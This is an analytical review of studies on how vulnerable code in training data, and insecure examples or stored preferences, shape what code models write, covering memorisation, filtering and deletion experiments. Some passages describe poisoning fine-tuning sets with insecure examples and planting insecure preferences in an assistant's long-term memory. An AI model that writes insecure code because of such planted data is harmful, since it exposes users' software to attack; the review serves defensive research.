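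A developer can reduce false alarms by acting only on a detector's high-confidence results. *Beyond CVEs* (Simion, van der Horst and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a classifier that searches bug reports for security problems. In a test on 5,307 reports, 100 of them about security, raising the required confidence from 0.50 to 0.98 increased precision from 48% to 91% and reduced recall only from 97% to 89%. Detecting flaws in code is harder than recognising a bug report about security, so a code filter would probably lose more recall.

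### Replacing old versions

Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing an old file with its newest version instead of deleting it. A program looks up the file's hash, finds commits in any public repository that changed the file, takes the version they produced, and repeats this until it finds nothing newer. This would replace all 944 unchanged copies of `search.py` with the fixed file, and deduplication would then reduce them to one.

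Replacement doesn't require anyone to know which change fixed a vulnerability. If larderlist's maintainers had repaired the query in a commit called "tidy up search", a search for CVE numbers would miss the commit, but replacement would still bring in the safe version. Jahanshahi and Mockus therefore suggest applying all updates instead of only those that look like fixes.

However, it isn't always clear which version is the newest. In their sample from the smaller dataset, 69,346 files had newer versions, an average of 1.6 each (111,453 in total), because different projects had changed the same file in different ways. One successor of `search.py` might contain the fix while another adds barcode scanning and keeps the flaw. Following the original project's history is a sensible rule, but it requires finding that project, and its current version may have a licence that the dataset excludes.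 The program also needs to detect when maintainers have undone a change, or it could alternate between two versions forever.

For the smaller dataset, replacement would mean fetching new contents for about nine million files, which is far less work than having a language model read every function. Replacement would not help with an edited copy that nobody has updated since, or with a flaw that nobody has fixed.

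### Flaws with no CVE, and flaws found too late

Many publicly reported flaws never get a CVE number. Simion and colleagues ran their classifier on 9,906 bug reports from gRPC, a framework that programs use to communicate over a network, and it flagged 232 as security-related. An expert who helps administer CVE numbers reviewed these and judged that 52 could plausibly qualify for one. None of the 52 matched the 11 CVEs listed for gRPC in the National Vulnerability Database. The project's maintainers had applied their security label to only three of the 52.

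Most of the 52 were of moderate severity, and a single expert judged them to be vulnerabilities, in a single project. But if they are all real, the 11 official entries cover only about one in six of gRPC's publicly described vulnerabilities. A hash list made from CVEs would miss the rest. Replacing old files would remove the ones that gRPC's developers have since fixed, even if nobody called the change a security fix.

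No list or replacement can deal with a flaw that nobody has found yet. In the C and C++ projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, vulnerabilities lasted an average of 1,501 days, and their lifetimes were roughly exponential. Of the undiscovered flaws in a snapshot that people will eventually find and fix, the share fixed within t days is therefore about:

1 − e^(−t/1,501)

A hash list updated a year after the code was collected would catch 22% of these flaws and miss the rest. A developer who trains a model that long after collecting the code should therefore update the list just before training. The share caught would take almost three years to reach half. AI tools that find flaws faster may shorten these times, if maintainers can keep up with the fixes.

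For this reason, Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend updating training sets regularly. But deleting a file from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so filtering out a flaw discovered after training affects only models trained later.

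## How exposure changes what a model writes

Deleting a known-vulnerable file from the training data makes a model's suggestions safer only if the model would otherwise have learned something harmful from it. Suppose a programmer starts a function that looks up a customer's orders, and a code model completes it with an SQL query that concatenates the user's input into the query text, as larderlist's `find_items` did. The model could have come to write that line in three ways.

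The model may have *recalled* the line, because `search.py` or its copies were in the training data. It may have a general *habit* of building queries this way, learned from thousands of unrelated files, and would have written much the same line without seeing larderlist. Or it may have *imitated* the programmer's own code, if the open file already contains similar queries.

| Route | Source of the insecure line | Effect of deleting larderlist's flawed file and its copies before training |
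|---|---|---|
| Recall | One file and its copies | Removes the source |
| Habit | Many unrelated files | Almost none |
| Imitation | The code in the prompt | None |

A single suggestion is seldom enough to tell whether a model is recalling a particular file. Joining a variable into a query is so common that a model could produce larderlist's exact line without recalling it from the file. To demonstrate recall, a researcher has to check whether a second model, as similar as possible but never trained on that file, also writes the line.

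### Repetition and recall

A model writes one token at a time, so it reproduces a passage only if it gets every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of p and picks tokens according to their probabilities, the chance of reproducing an n-token passage is pⁿ. For 50 tokens, that is about 0.5% if p is 0.9, and about 61% if p is 0.99.

Each additional time a model trains on a passage, p tends to rise a little, so extra copies can turn a passage the model almost never reproduces into one it reproduces most of the time. With 41 copies of `search.py` and five passes over the data, a model would train on the file 205 times. Deduplicating to one copy would reduce that to five.

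Experiments partly support this. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) tried to extract training data from code models and found that they were more likely to have memorised frequent snippets, such as the licence texts that many projects include. But the models had also memorised some unique snippets. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites work that disputes whether exact repetition alone drives memorisation. Deduplication should therefore reduce recall of training data, but models may still recall some of it.

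*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often recall happens. It compares four open models before and after further training on particular code. The researchers gave each version the first line of a function from that code, with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had it write the rest of the function. They counted a function as memorised only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one did not.

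On one set of Python functions, the later version of OLMo-3-32B wrote a near-copy of the original in 1.6% of cases, and the earlier version did so in 1.2%. Without the earlier version for comparison, most of the 1.6% would have looked like recall of the new data. The earlier version might have seen nearly identical code elsewhere, or the functions might have been easy to predict.

Across all the models and datasets, the models had memorised between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions nearly word for word. They had memorised another 0.3% to 3.4% with the same behaviour but different text. To find these, Meeus and colleagues had an AI agent run the original and generated functions on about ten inputs, and required the same results on at least 80% of them. A text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that this test caught.

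Memorisation of behaviour was more common for functions with many similar, even if not identical, variants in the training data. It was also 20–70% more common in OLMo-3-32B than in the 7B version, which has about a fifth as many adjustable numbers (*parameters*).

A vulnerability could therefore reappear in code that no hash or text comparison would link to the original file. But the study did not look for vulnerabilities, and a function can match the original on 80% of ordinary inputs without sharing its flaw. The percentages also apply only to functions of 10 to 50 lines that a language model selected for containing meaningful logic.

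### Which bugs and fixes were in the training data

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training on flawed code leads a model to write it, using 16,899 pairs of flawed and fixed code and a way to check which of them were in the model's training data. The pairs come from ManySStuBs4J, a collection of "simple, stupid bugs" from open-source Java projects. Each bug is a mistake in a single statement that a small change repairs, such as a wrong number or a call to the wrong method. The bugs were not selected for their relevance to security, and most would probably be useless to an attacker, so the study is only indirect evidence about vulnerabilities.

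The researchers looked for each bug and each fix in The Stack v2 using a tool called Data Portraits. It divides each file into consecutive 50-character pieces, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and stores them in a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure that can check whether it contains a given piece, with a false-positive rate of about one in a thousand. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must include a complete piece, because at most 49 characters come before the first one. Most of the bugs are shorter, so the researchers extended them to 99 characters with the code on either side.

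The surrounding code has to match as well, so the test would usually miss the same faulty statement in an unrelated file. The test can also produce false matches. A bug and its fix share most of their text, so a sample that leaves out the changed characters will match both, even if only one of them was in the dataset. Some pairs in the "both" group below may therefore belong in one of the two groups under it.

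| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |

So for about two thirds of the pairs, the models had seen neither version in its original surroundings. When the dataset contained just one version, it was the fix in 68% of cases (2,335 of 3,444). Al-Kaswan and colleagues had pointed out that a bug exists before its fix and can spread to forks in the meantime, which is a reason to expect the buggy version to be more common.

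How the two datasets were built probably explains much of this. Every bug in the collection had been fixed, and BigCode took only the latest commit from each repository. The collection dates from 2020 and BigCode's snapshot from September 2023, so the fixes had been in the original projects for about three years or more. The results would look worse for recently fixed bugs, and might also look worse for code from popular libraries such as libpng, whose flawed file was far more common than the fixed one.

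Bugs that appeared without their fix had lasted an average of 14,152 commits, compared with 6,169 for the whole collection. A bug that survives longer has more time to spread. But busy projects also make more commits and attract more copying, so the age of the bug may not be the cause.

### What the models wrote

Al-Kaswan and colleagues then tested five open models: three sizes of StarCoder2, Mellum-4B from JetBrains, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. All had trained on The Stack v2 or parts of it. Each model received the code before the statement and wrote five continuations. A continuation counted as the bug or the fix only if it matched that text exactly.

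In all four groups, the models wrote the bug considerably more often than the fix. They wrote the bug most often when the training data contained only the bug, and least often when it contained neither version. Training on only the fix had a much smaller effect, making StarCoder2 somewhat more likely to write the fix and changing SmolLM3 little or not at all. The three sizes of StarCoder2, from 3 to 15 billion parameters, behaved almost the same.

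The models also wrote the bug more often than the fix for the 11,286 pairs with neither version in the training data. Apart from the few cases that the membership test missed, they can't have recalled these bugs from the original files, so the bugs must have been likely continuations given everything else the models had learned. The bug was in the training data for only 3,278 pairs, or 19%, so even a perfect filter for the tested bugs would have left the other 81% of the test unchanged.

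The result doesn't show that models make more mistakes than programmers do, because in all of these places a programmer had first written a bug that got past any tests and reviews. A model that predicts what a programmer would write will match the first attempt more often than the later correction. Comparing error rates would also require the many places where the programmer was right the first time.

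Exposure also may not have caused the difference between the groups. Code that appears in a large dataset may be more conventional than other code, and so easier to predict. If that explained the difference, we would expect a similar increase in fixes when the models had seen only the fix, but that increase was small.

### Probabilities and generated code disagree

The researchers also measured the probabilities that the models gave to each version, without having them write anything. One of their measures is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

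(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Another is the lowest probability of any token in the statement. The table gives the share of pairs in which the fix scored higher than the bug.

| Model and measure | Only bug seen | Neither seen | Both seen | Only fix seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B, geometric mean | 44% | 57% | 51% | 62% |
| SmolLM3, geometric mean | 44% | 56% | 49% | 54% |
| StarCoder2-7B, lowest probability | 78% | 76% | 73% | 68% |
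| SmolLM3, lowest probability | 79% | 79% | 77% | 72% |

The geometric mean depends on exposure in much the same lopsided way as the generated code. Compared with pairs that the models had not seen, seeing only the bug reduced the share for the fix by 12 or 13 percentage points. Seeing only the fix raised it by 5 points for StarCoder2-7B and lowered it by 2 for SmolLM3. (A further measure, perplexity, is simply 1 divided by the geometric mean, so the two should always agree. The published figures for Mellum-4B do not, and some of them must be wrong.)

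The lowest token probability favoured the fix in every group. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that it reflects something fundamental about correct code, beyond pattern matching. That seems too strong, because the measure favoured the fix at least as much when the models had seen only the bug as in any other group, and least when they had seen only the fix. The measure also seems to rest on fewer pairs than the geometric mean. For Mellum-4B and bugs that involve a wrong number, its counts add up to 35 pairs with only the fix seen, compared with 118 for the geometric mean. The least likely token is probably often one that both versions share, which would leave a tie.

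StarCoder2-7B rated the fix higher in 57% of the unseen pairs but still wrote the bug more often. Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of tokens when a model writes. Length may also contribute. The rating is the geometric mean of a statement's token probabilities, which adjusts for length, but the chance of writing the statement is their product, which does not. Suppose a bug has 8 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and its fix has 12 tokens with 0.82 each. The fix has the higher geometric mean, but the model writes the bug with a probability of 0.8⁸, or 17%, and the fix with 0.82¹², or 9%. Fixes were longer than bugs only slightly more often than not, so length can't be the whole explanation.

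The effect of exposure also varied with the type of bug. For wrong numbers, Mellum-4B gave the fix the higher geometric mean in 87 of 118 pairs when it had seen only the fix, and in 56 of 158 when it had seen only the bug. For wrong operators, such as `<` in place of `<=`, all the models favoured the fix regardless of what they had seen, possibly because the surrounding code often indicates which operator makes sense but may not show whether a number should be 30 or 60. If so, memory would matter most for details that can't be worked out from the context. Many security settings, including key lengths and time limits, are details of this kind, but the study did not include them.

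### How many generated bugs are exact copies

Earlier work had found that models repeat old mistakes, but had not checked what was in the models' training data. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, on the same collection of Java bugs. Codex was almost twice as likely to write the bug as the fix.

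In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the bugs that models write are exact copies of historical ones. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs, and gave each model the code that comes before the faulty line. They then sorted the first line the model wrote by whether it matched or more closely resembled the faulty line or the corrected one. The last column of the table shows exact copies of the faulty line as a share of all completions that matched it or resembled it more than the corrected line.

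| Model | Exact fix | Exact bug | Resembled the bug | Exact share of buggy lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 32 | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 87 | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 95 | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 65 | 113 | 36.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 42 | 105 | 28.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 27 | 88 | 23.5% |
| CodeGen-350M | 30 | 26 | 119 | 17.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 34 | 18 | 102 | 15.0% |

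In the paper's table, the seven main models wrote 1,043 buggy lines, of which 415, or 39.8%, were exact copies of historical bugs. This count excludes DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers tested separately. The paper's headline figure is higher, at 44.44%.

Counting only exact matches, the seven main models wrote the fix 495 times and the bug 415 times. Only GPT-4o wrote the bug more often, by one case. With near matches included, the two were almost equally common. This differs from the results on the simple Java bugs, perhaps because Defects4J is a popular benchmark whose fixes have appeared in many places. Whatever the reason, code models do not always write the bug more often than the fix.

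The models did worse on lines that programmers had gotten wrong than on ordinary lines. GPT-4 wrote the correct line exactly in 12.3% of the bug cases, compared with 29.9% of cases where a comparable line had never needed fixing. Some places in a program are difficult for both programmers and models, so a model can make the same mistake as a programmer without copying it.

Guo and colleagues treat exact matches as a sign of memorisation, but they did not check the training data, and a short line can match by chance. They got better evidence by repeating the test on ConDefects, a dataset of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen. GPT-4o's share of exact matches fell from 82.6% on Defects4J to 21% on ConDefects (117 of 567 buggy lines), while Gemma-7B's rose slightly, from 15% to 19%. GPT-4o had therefore probably memorised a large part of Defects4J,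 and Gemma-7B probably had not. Some of the drop could be due to the different kinds of programs in the two datasets.

A different method also found little memorisation in smaller open models. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to test questions and measured how much the answers got worse. A model reciting from memory should fail abruptly when the wording changes, while one that has learned the general principle should still answer well. Across eight open models, Defects4J had sensitivity scores of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other tests of program repair. CVEfixes, the dataset of real vulnerabilities, scored below 0.1.

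The low score for CVEfixes is weak evidence about what models would write. It may mean that models don't remember specific vulnerabilities, but a model that gives the same answer to every question would also score low, because small changes would never alter its answer. This is a real possibility, since models often give a flawed function and its fixed version the same verdict.

### Insecure code in the prompt

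A coding assistant also reads the programmer's existing code, which may be full of old flaws. If models imitated those flaws, cleaner training data would not help much in an insecure project.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested this with 200 C and C++ functions that had known vulnerabilities of 75 types. They showed each function to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, once with the vulnerability and once with the fix. Each time, the model had to write a function for a different problem in the same programming style. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of weakness as the vulnerable original.

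On average, the judge found the weakness in 48.7% of the functions written after a vulnerable example and in 45.4% of those written after a fixed one. The difference ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points across models and was not statistically significant for any of them. Other instructions gave similar results, including one that told the models to follow the example's approach to error handling and input checks. Wu and colleagues conclude that models do not pick up vulnerabilities from a single example in the prompt.

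The effect seems small, but the experiment can't show that it is zero. With 200 functions in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, and all six models differed in the same direction. The paper also gives counts that don't fit these percentages. On average across the models, the weakness appeared after the vulnerable example but not the fixed one in 47.8 cases, and after the fixed example but not the vulnerable one in 31.2, which would be a difference of about 8 points.

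The rates of 45% and 49% are doubtful because language models often flag safe code as vulnerable. The same model judged both groups, so this should not favour either, but random errors would hide part of any real difference. The experiment also had no group without example code in the prompt, so it can't show whether fixed code makes a model's output safer than no example.

Writing a new function for an unrelated problem is also a weak test of whether a model imitates insecure code. Assistants more often continue a file in which the next query or memory copy closely resembles the previous one, and a model is probably more likely to repeat the insecure form there.

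Stated preferences may have more influence than examples. Some assistants keep notes about a user between sessions. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) added insecure preferences to these notes and gave the assistants 100 Python tasks covering 45 types of weakness. The assistants' code contained more types of weakness with the notes than without them. Most of the additional types involved encryption, key handling, or settings for secure web connections. A type counted if it appeared in even one output, so the result does not show how often the assistants wrote insecure code.

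The paper suggests that the models avoided these weaknesses without the notes partly because open-source code for encryption and secure connections often follows standard, safe practice. If so, patterns learned from many files can also make a model's code safer.

### A snippet from 2010

The clearest example of a flaw that passed from programmers to chatbots is a short piece of JavaScript, which *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) traced through fifteen years of tutorials, forum answers and projects. The code is a simple file server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. It adds the path from a web request to the name of a public folder and returns the file it finds there. Because a path can contain steps that lead out of that folder, an attacker can request private files from elsewhere on the machine. This weakness is called *path traversal*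 (CWE-22).

The oldest copy the researchers found was posted in 2010 on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing snippets, where it received 543 stars and 204 forks. A commenter warned in 2012 that it was vulnerable. When another developer raised the same concern in 2014, somebody tested the code and declared it safe. Commenters had the same argument again in 2018. Meanwhile, the snippet had spread to a community-written page on Mozilla's site for developers and to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The Mozilla page had the flaw from 2015 to 2022, and one of the Stack Overflow pages has had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses also taught the snippet.

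The people who tested it probably used a web browser or a common command-line tool. These programs remove the steps that lead out of the folder before they send a path, so the server never received the dangerous request. An attacker can use a program that sends the path unchanged. The test therefore couldn't show whether the server was safe, though each developer who ran it had an honest reason to reassure the others.

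To count the affected projects, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files with the snippet's typical function names and found 40,546 projects. They filtered the files with Semgrep, started the remaining programs in isolation and attacked them automatically. The attack worked on 1,756 projects. The true number must be higher, because GitHub limits its search results and many programs did not start automatically. Of the 30 most popular projects that failed to start, nine were vulnerable when the researchers ran them by hand.

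The researchers sent 464 reports with full details, and 63 projects (14%) fixed the flaw. The maintainers of very popular projects, whom the researchers contacted privately, fixed it more often, in 13 of 31 cases (42%). Some of the others replied that they used the server only for testing, and two thought the report was spam.

They then asked eight chatbots, counting the different modes of Microsoft's Copilot separately, to write a file server of this kind. They made each request ten times per chatbot and attacked every program the chatbots wrote.

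| Request | Vulnerable programs, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 (95%) |
| Make that server secure (a follow-up to the first request) | 42 (53%) |
| Write a secure file server | 56 (70%) |

Because the researchers attacked the programs, these numbers don't depend on assessments by a static analyser or a language model. GPT-3.5 and one of the Copilot modes produced no secure servers for any of the requests.

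Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots learned the flaw from the many copies of the snippet. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't include a model trained without the snippet. Adding a requested path to a folder name is the obvious way to write a file server, and the programmer who wrote the 2010 version presumably came up with it independently. A model might do the same after training on ordinary file-handling code. The requests also ruled out third-party libraries, which many programmers would use to serve files safely, so the 95% probably overstates how often the flaw would appear in everyday use.

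If the chatbots learned the flaw from the snippet, a filter for known-vulnerable files would have missed most of the sources. Each project had adapted the code in its own way, so the researchers had to search by function names, and hardly any of the 1,756 projects can have had a CVE entry for the flaw before anyone reported it. The snippet also appeared in forum answers and course materials, which a dataset of repositories doesn't include. A static analyser would do better, since Semgrep has public rules for this weakness, but of the 4,489 flagged programs that the researchers could start, 2,733 (about 61%) withstood the attack.

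GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its 76 failures in 80 trials can't be used to predict what current models would write. The test is easy to repeat on current models, since it needs only a few dozen requests and a program that attacks the servers they write.

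## Experiments that change the amount of insecure code in training

The chatbots that wrote vulnerable file servers may have learned the flaw from copies of the 2010 snippet, but only a comparison with a model trained without those copies could show whether they did. Such comparisons are rare because each one takes at least two rounds of training. Researchers studying insecure code have mostly run them in fine-tuning, where the training set is small enough to change and reuse. Some deleted code that an analyser had flagged, and others deliberately added insecure code.

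### Deleting flagged functions

Improta, Tufano and colleagues ran the largest deletion experiment (*Quality In, Quality Out*, 2025). They took Python functions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and kept 5.5 million that had a usable English description and were not too long. The model receives each function's description and first line and must write the whole function. They used 4,413,130 examples for training and set aside 551,641 for testing.

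Semgrep, running 686 rules, flagged 219,723 of the training functions, or 4.98%. Another 37,253 were not valid Python. Improta and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, once on the full set and once on the 4,156,154 functions left after they deleted both groups. Each version wrote all 551,641 test functions, and Semgrep checked the results.

| | Before fine-tuning | After the full set | After the cleaned set |
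|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that Semgrep flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Functions identical to the original | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. The difference between 51% and 50% is one or two problems, and a test this small could easily miss a drop of several points. But the two fine-tuned versions also reproduced the original function equally often in the much larger test, so cleaning the data probably reduced correctness only slightly, if at all.

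Cleaning reduced flagged functions by almost two thirds, but most of the flags were unrelated to security. More than half of the issues in the training set were lapses such as opening a file without stating its text encoding. Only about 20% of the flagged functions had a security issue, or roughly 44,000 functions, 1% of the training set. The most common security issue was CWE-502, rebuilding program objects from data that an attacker may have written. SQL injection was also among the top five.

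Improta and colleagues give the total number of issues in each model's output and the percentage of each type. Multiplying the two gives approximate counts:

| Type of issue | Before fine-tuning | After the full set | After the cleaned set | Fall from cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Best practice | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | 45% |
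| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | 32% |
| All types | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | 69% |

Security issues fell by 45%, much less than the 69% for all issues. Maintainability issues accounted for two thirds of the total fall, and security issues for less than 5%. The maintainability issues in the models' output are largely method names without the parentheses that would call the method, and `if` statements whose branches do the same thing.

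The paper does not test the security figures separately. These figures count issues, and one function can have several. But with thousands of issues on each side of the comparison, the choice of test functions can hardly explain a 45% fall.

### Why the odds ratio is so much higher

Improta and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 6.37, which they interpret as six times higher odds of getting a low-quality function from the model trained on the full set. The two rates don't support that reading. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so the ratio of the odds is:

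(0.0585 / 0.9415) / (0.0216 / 0.9784) = 2.8

The figure of 6.37 comes from McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same tasks and ignores every task on which both got the same verdict. Its odds ratio is normally the number of tasks where only the first model's function had a flag, divided by the number where only the second model's did. The rates imply about 32,270 flagged functions for the model trained on the full set and 11,920 for the one trained on the cleaned set. Only one set of counts fits both these totals and a ratio of 6.37:

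| | Cleaned-set model flagged | Cleaned-set model not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full-set model flagged | 8,100 | 24,100 |
| Full-set model not flagged | 3,800 | 515,600 |

The reported figure is 24,100 divided by 3,800, apart from rounding. It describes only the 5% of tasks on which the verdicts differed, so the ratio of 2.8 is more useful to a programmer choosing between the two models. For security issues alone, the ratio of the counts is 1.8.

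Cleaning the training data removed some flagged functions from the model's output, but the paired counts also show about 3,800 cases where the model trained on clean code wrote a flagged function and the other model did not.

### When the same program filters and grades

The researchers used Semgrep both to choose which functions to delete and to check the model's output, so the measured improvement may be larger than the real one. Suppose that a model writes ten insecure SQL queries in every thousand functions, and that Semgrep's rules cover only six of them. If the researchers delete all the queries that Semgrep detects in the training data, the model may stop writing those six. Semgrep would then detect no insecure queries, although four remained. In the worst case, the model would write all ten queries in forms that the rules miss, and Semgrep would still detect none.

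Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured this effect in a different setting. They gave models analyser warnings while the models were writing code, then graded the programs with both the analysers and an independent judge, a language model whose verdicts they had checked against human ones. The warnings significantly raised the share of clean, working programs in all 12 comparisons when the analysers were used for grading, but the judge's verdicts showed a significant security gain in only two.

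Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with its own security tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an older comparison on code from GitHub Copilot, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual review found it in 73.84%.

The choice of grader can also change which method looks best. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compared static analysis with real attacks on 28,984 working generated programs, and the two disagreed on 36.8% of them. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the attacks broke into and flagged 27% of those that withstood them. Different methods of securing code scored best under each test, partly because static analysis gave credit to code that merely contained defensive patterns.

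Improta and colleagues checked 400 random Semgrep flags by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct. This largely rules out false alarms as a problem, but the check didn't cover flaws that Semgrep missed. If the sample resembled the flags in the training set, perhaps 80 of the 400 concerned security.

A flag can also be correct without indicating a security problem. In the paper's main example, the task is to write a function that creates a hashed column from a vehicle's listing number. The model trained on the full set used MD5, an old hash function that is unsafe for digital signatures, and the model trained on the cleaned set used the stronger SHA-256. Semgrep correctly flagged MD5, but if the column only labels the listings, an attacker has nothing to exploit in either version.

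Even so, the security gain is unlikely to be zero. Some of the rules flag plainly dangerous code, such as code that runs a command a user typed in, and writing less of it improves security. But the 45% fall is in what Semgrep flags, and exploitable flaws could have fallen by a good deal less.

### Where the remaining issues came from

The model fine-tuned on the cleaned set still produced about 2,760 security issues, although Semgrep had found none in that set. The model must have learned them in pretraining, learned them from insecure functions in the cleaned set that Semgrep had missed, or made mistakes of its own. In the second case, Semgrep would have detected the flaws in the model's output because they took a slightly different form there.

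Pretraining is a likely source, because nobody cleaned the two trillion tokens that DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from. Before any fine-tuning, it wrote about 5,150 security issues on the same tasks. Fine-tuning on the full set hardly changed this number, while the cleaned set cut it nearly in half. Clean code late in training can therefore apparently weaken an insecure habit from pretraining without removing it. (The comparison is rough, since 15% of the functions from before fine-tuning had syntax errors, and Semgrep may have missed issues in broken code.)

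Removing the same code before pretraining could have a larger effect, because the model might never learn the insecure patterns. It could also have a smaller effect, because the fine-tuning examples came last and had exactly the same format as the test, which gave them more influence on the results than most pretraining files would have.

It is also unclear which deletions reduced the security issues. Improta and colleagues removed about 257,000 functions, of which only some 44,000 had a security issue. They didn't train a model with only those 44,000 removed, or one with 257,000 functions chosen at random removed. The random comparison matters less, because losing a random 6% of a large training set would be very unlikely to cut the flag rate by more than half. But the functions flagged for other reasons may have come from careless programmers and had security flaws that Semgrep missed,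 so deleting them may have helped too.

The training and test sets may also contain similar functions, since both came from the same pool and the paper describes no step to keep each project's functions in the same set. If a test function had a near-copy in the training set, deleting the flagged copy would remove the code that the model would otherwise have repeated. The result would then partly reflect the removal of memorized code and overstate the effect on new projects.

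Improta and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one language. They also trained the model only once on each dataset, so nobody knows how much the flag rate would vary between runs on the same data.

Semgrep selected the functions to delete by their insecure coding patterns, and nobody checked whether any came from a known-vulnerable version of a file. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a model's coding patterns follow those in its fine-tuning data, but leaves open whether deleting files with a CVE would help.

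### A smaller test with Bandit

The other deletion experiment, *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025), is much less informative. Xia and Alalfi used a quarter of the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented functions from popular GitHub repositories. Bandit flagged 6,965 of the 113,811 functions, or 6%, and they fine-tuned one copy of the small model CodeT5 on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones.

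Six per cent is about six times the share flagged for security issues in the other experiment. Part of the gap arises because the tools define vulnerabilities differently. For example, Bandit counts a web request with no time limit as a vulnerability, while Semgrep lists it under best practice. The share of "insecure" code in a training set therefore depends heavily on the analyser, even before accounting for false positives.

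Xia and Alalfi gave each model five requests and graded the answers by hand and with Bandit. They repeated each request three times but got the same answer every time, so they had only five distinct answers per model.

| Request | Model trained on all functions | Model trained on unflagged functions |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Endless parameter checks, no encryption | The same |
| Look up a user in a database | Joins the name into the SQL query | Uses placeholders |
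| Run a shell command | Repeated checks, never runs the command | Repeated checks, never runs the command |
| Evaluate an expression | Does not work | Does not work |
| Load data from a file | Uses the safe JSON format | Uses the safe JSON format |

Three of the five requests produced code too broken to assess for security. On the last one, both models chose a safe format, although the first model's function reads the data into one variable and returns another, a bug the graders missed.

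In the remaining case, the database lookup, only the model trained on filtered code used placeholders, which are the fix for SQL injection. The filter should produce this difference, but the safer answer repeats the same condition about ten times and would not run without editing. The difference could also be due to chance. If two identical models each used placeholders half the time, there would be a one-in-four chance that the first used them and the second did not. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak, and the opposite result would have been equally weak evidence.

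The company Sonar claims a larger effect for a commercial service. In *Announcing SonarSweep*, Shaukat, Sonar's chief executive, reports that models wrote up to 67% fewer vulnerabilities and up to 42% fewer bugs after fine-tuning on data that Sonar's analyser had cleaned. The tests covered 4,442 Java assignments and models as large as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, so the claim isn't limited to Python or one small model. But 67% was the best result, and Shaukat doesn't give the typical one. Sonar's analyser also graded the code. And because the service repairs some code and deletes the rest, we can't tell from these results what deletion alone achieves.

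### Adding insecure code

Researchers can add different amounts of insecure code to training data and measure how a model's output changes. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, did this with 823 short Python examples, each with an English description. Three small models trained only on safe code wrote no vulnerable answers to 100 test descriptions. The researchers then retrained the models with between 5 and 40 insecure examples of one kind and checked every answer by hand.

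Twenty insecure examples (2.9% of the training set) were enough to clearly change the output. The two pretrained models gave vulnerable answers to between 12% and 41% of the relevant descriptions. A model without pretraining did so for 6% to 9%. For the pretrained models, each additional five examples raised the rate by about 5.3 percentage points on average. With 40 examples (5.8% of the set), the highest rate was 81%. Each group had only 33 or 34 test descriptions, so 12% is 4 answers and 41% is 14.

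Although 5.8% of the data was enough to produce an 81% failure rate, most of the other 94% had nothing to do with the tested tasks. Two of the three kinds of weakness had 73 examples each. If 33 of each went into the test, as the totals imply, about 40 of each remained for training. At a dose of 20, about half the relevant training examples would then have been insecure. At the highest dose nearly all of them must have been, so a model that learned to do a task insecurely would be following most of the relevant examples it saw.

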